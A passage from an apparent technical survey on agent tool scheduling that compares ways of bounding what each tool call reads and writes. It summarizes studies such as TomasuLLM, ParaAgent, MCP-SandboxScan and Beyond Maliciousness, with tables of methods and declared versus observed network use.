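After finding the omission in the mail server's log, the company discards the declaration. If it has no other upper bound for `create_event`, it must assume the worst-case footprint, which leaves pairs 1–4 and 2–4 undecided and only six pairs known to be independent. The source-code bound shows that those two pairs are also independent, provided no remote service can change the local disk, which restores the correct total of eight. A coarse bound can therefore be worth keeping even when a more detailed one seems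 to make it unnecessary.

### The methods compared

| Method | When available | Access needed | Kind of bound | Reads or writes | Resource detail | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP hints | Before the call | The tool list | Upper, if true | Mostly writes | None | A false or missing hint |
| Declared footprints | Before the call | The author's declaration | Upper, if complete | Both | Patterns over arguments | An omitted effect |
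| Checked effect types | Before the call | Code in a suitable language | Upper, if basic operations have correct labels | Both | Kind of effect, sometimes a folder | A wrong label |
| Source-code analysis | Before the call | The tool's code and its libraries' code or labels | Upper, if the call graph and labels are complete | Both | Usually only the kind of effect | A missing function call |
| Sandbox limits | Before the call | Control of the machine | Upper, enforced | Both | Files, folders and addresses | A way around the limits |
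| System-call tracing | After a run | The machine that runs the tool | Lower; exact for that run if complete | Both | Files and network addresses | Effects on other runs or remote machines |
| Before-and-after comparison | After a run | The state before and after | Lower | Net writes only | Files or database rows | Reads and temporary changes |
| Request logs | After a request | The service or a proxy | Lower | Both | Addresses or keys | Effects behind the service |
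| Language-model inference | Before or after | Text about the tool or from the agent | Neither | Both | As fine as the question | Typical effects mistaken for all effects |
| Worst-case footprint | Always | None | Upper | Both | None | Rules out every reordering |

### Systems that combine several methods

Some systems described earlier already follow parts of these rules. Adam and colleagues get an upper bound from source-code analysis and narrow it with limits that a sandbox enforces during the call. Lamprou and colleagues use a language model to find out how to run a command, but determine the command's effects by tracing its runs.

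The broadest combination is a runtime for coding agents that Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, built to save time during slow calls. While one call is running, a small model predicts the next one, and TomasuLLM runs the prediction in a private copy of the files. If the agent then makes exactly that call, it may receive the finished result immediately. TomasuLLM chooses its evidence according to the kind of call:

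- For simple tools, it derives what the call reads from the arguments and the current state.
- For shell commands, it uses Riker's tracer to record reads, writes and failed lookups.
- For tests that contact a shared server process, it records which version of the code the process has loaded, because the tracer doesn't follow that process.
- If it can't establish what a call depends on or changes, it runs the call in its normal place in the sequence.

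Before releasing a call's result, TomasuLLM checks that every file the call read is still current and that every file the call looked for but didn't find is still missing. In one session, it ran a syntax check on `logic.js` early. The agent then edited the file, so TomasuLLM discarded the result and reran the syntax check.

This method lets a scheduler use a trace of the actual run. TomasuLLM doesn't need a complete list in advance of what a command might read, because it can check what the command did read before keeping or discarding the result. This works only if it can hold back the command's effects until then. It could run `make test` early in a copy, but `send_email` would have to run in its normal order because TomasuLLM blocks network sends during early runs.

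Yu and colleagues checked 4,010 of TomasuLLM's decisions and found no wrongly accepted results. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 0.075%. The sample came from only 18 pairs of runs, and decisions within a run may share weaknesses, so the true limit is probably higher. Yu and colleagues also planted 20 hidden dependencies, including a renamed directory and a file that appeared after a failed lookup, and TomasuLLM detected all of them. These tests cover only the kinds of dependency the researchers thought of. Even with its precautions, TomasuLLM improved average speed by a factor of 1.27 to 1.35 on three benchmarks.

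*ParaAgent* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a language model judges a pair directly. Its prompt gives the model the names, descriptions and required arguments of two tools, and asks whether one must finish before the other starts. The model may report a firm dependency only if it can name a value or state that the later tool needs from the earlier one. This reverses the scheduling procedure's burden of proof. The definition also omits cases where both calls write to the same resource, or where the later call overwrites something the earlier one read. A model following this prompt would probably clear both 4–5 and 3–4, because `send_email` needs nothing from `create_event`, and `create_event` can run without the search.

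### Comparisons on the same calls

No published benchmark appears to run all these methods on the same tool calls and score the results against known footprints. TomasuLLM assigns different methods to different calls, so it doesn't compare them on the same calls. The closest studies compare two methods at a time, and most of them classify whole tools or servers instead of listing the resources each call reads and writes.

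Lamprou and colleagues come closest for individual commands, with 88 handwritten specifications to compare with the results of traced runs. *Auditing MCP Servers*, by Huang and colleagues, also uses static and dynamic analysis on the same servers, but only two of the nine allowed a real comparison. The scanner in *My Credentials, Please*, by Huang and colleagues (a different team), uses source code to select suspicious tools, then runs them to see whether they access files outside their inferred scope. It applies the two methods in sequence, so its results don't show what each would have found alone.

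*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combined static analysis with sandboxed runs to study 6,309 listings of agent skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads and follows. It found evidence that half the listings could run shell commands and that 31% could write files. Users could see almost none of these capabilities when they installed a skill, and the permission system meant to declare them had little effect. These figures describe what a skill could do, so they can't show whether two particular calls conflict.

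Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, compared the declared and observed network use of 33 MCP servers. They inferred declared use from the tools' names, descriptions and registration code, then called selected tools and looked for signs of network activity.

| | Network activity observed | None observed |
|---|---|---|
| Network use declared | 5 | 14 |
| No network use declared | 4 | 10 |

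The results for the 14 servers in the top right are consistent with their declarations, because the test calls may not have triggered the network code. The four servers in the bottom left show a mismatch, but Tan and colleagues note that their classifier may have missed a declaration. On one of these four servers, a tool for desktop settings tried to contact an outside host that supports a web browser.

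Network activity appeared on 5 of the 19 servers that declared network use (26%) and 4 of the 14 that didn't (29%). In this small sample, the declarations didn't help predict which servers would use the network during the test. The researchers also avoided tools whose names suggested writing or deleting, so the comparison gives little information about the writes that matter most to a scheduler.

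EffectWorld would be a good place to start a fuller comparison, because Kovalenko and Redchych built all its tools and can reset its state. Researchers could hide the declarations, let each method estimate the footprints, then run every pair of calls in both orders. So far, its published tests have measured how well models use the tools, not how well anyone can recover what the tools read and write.
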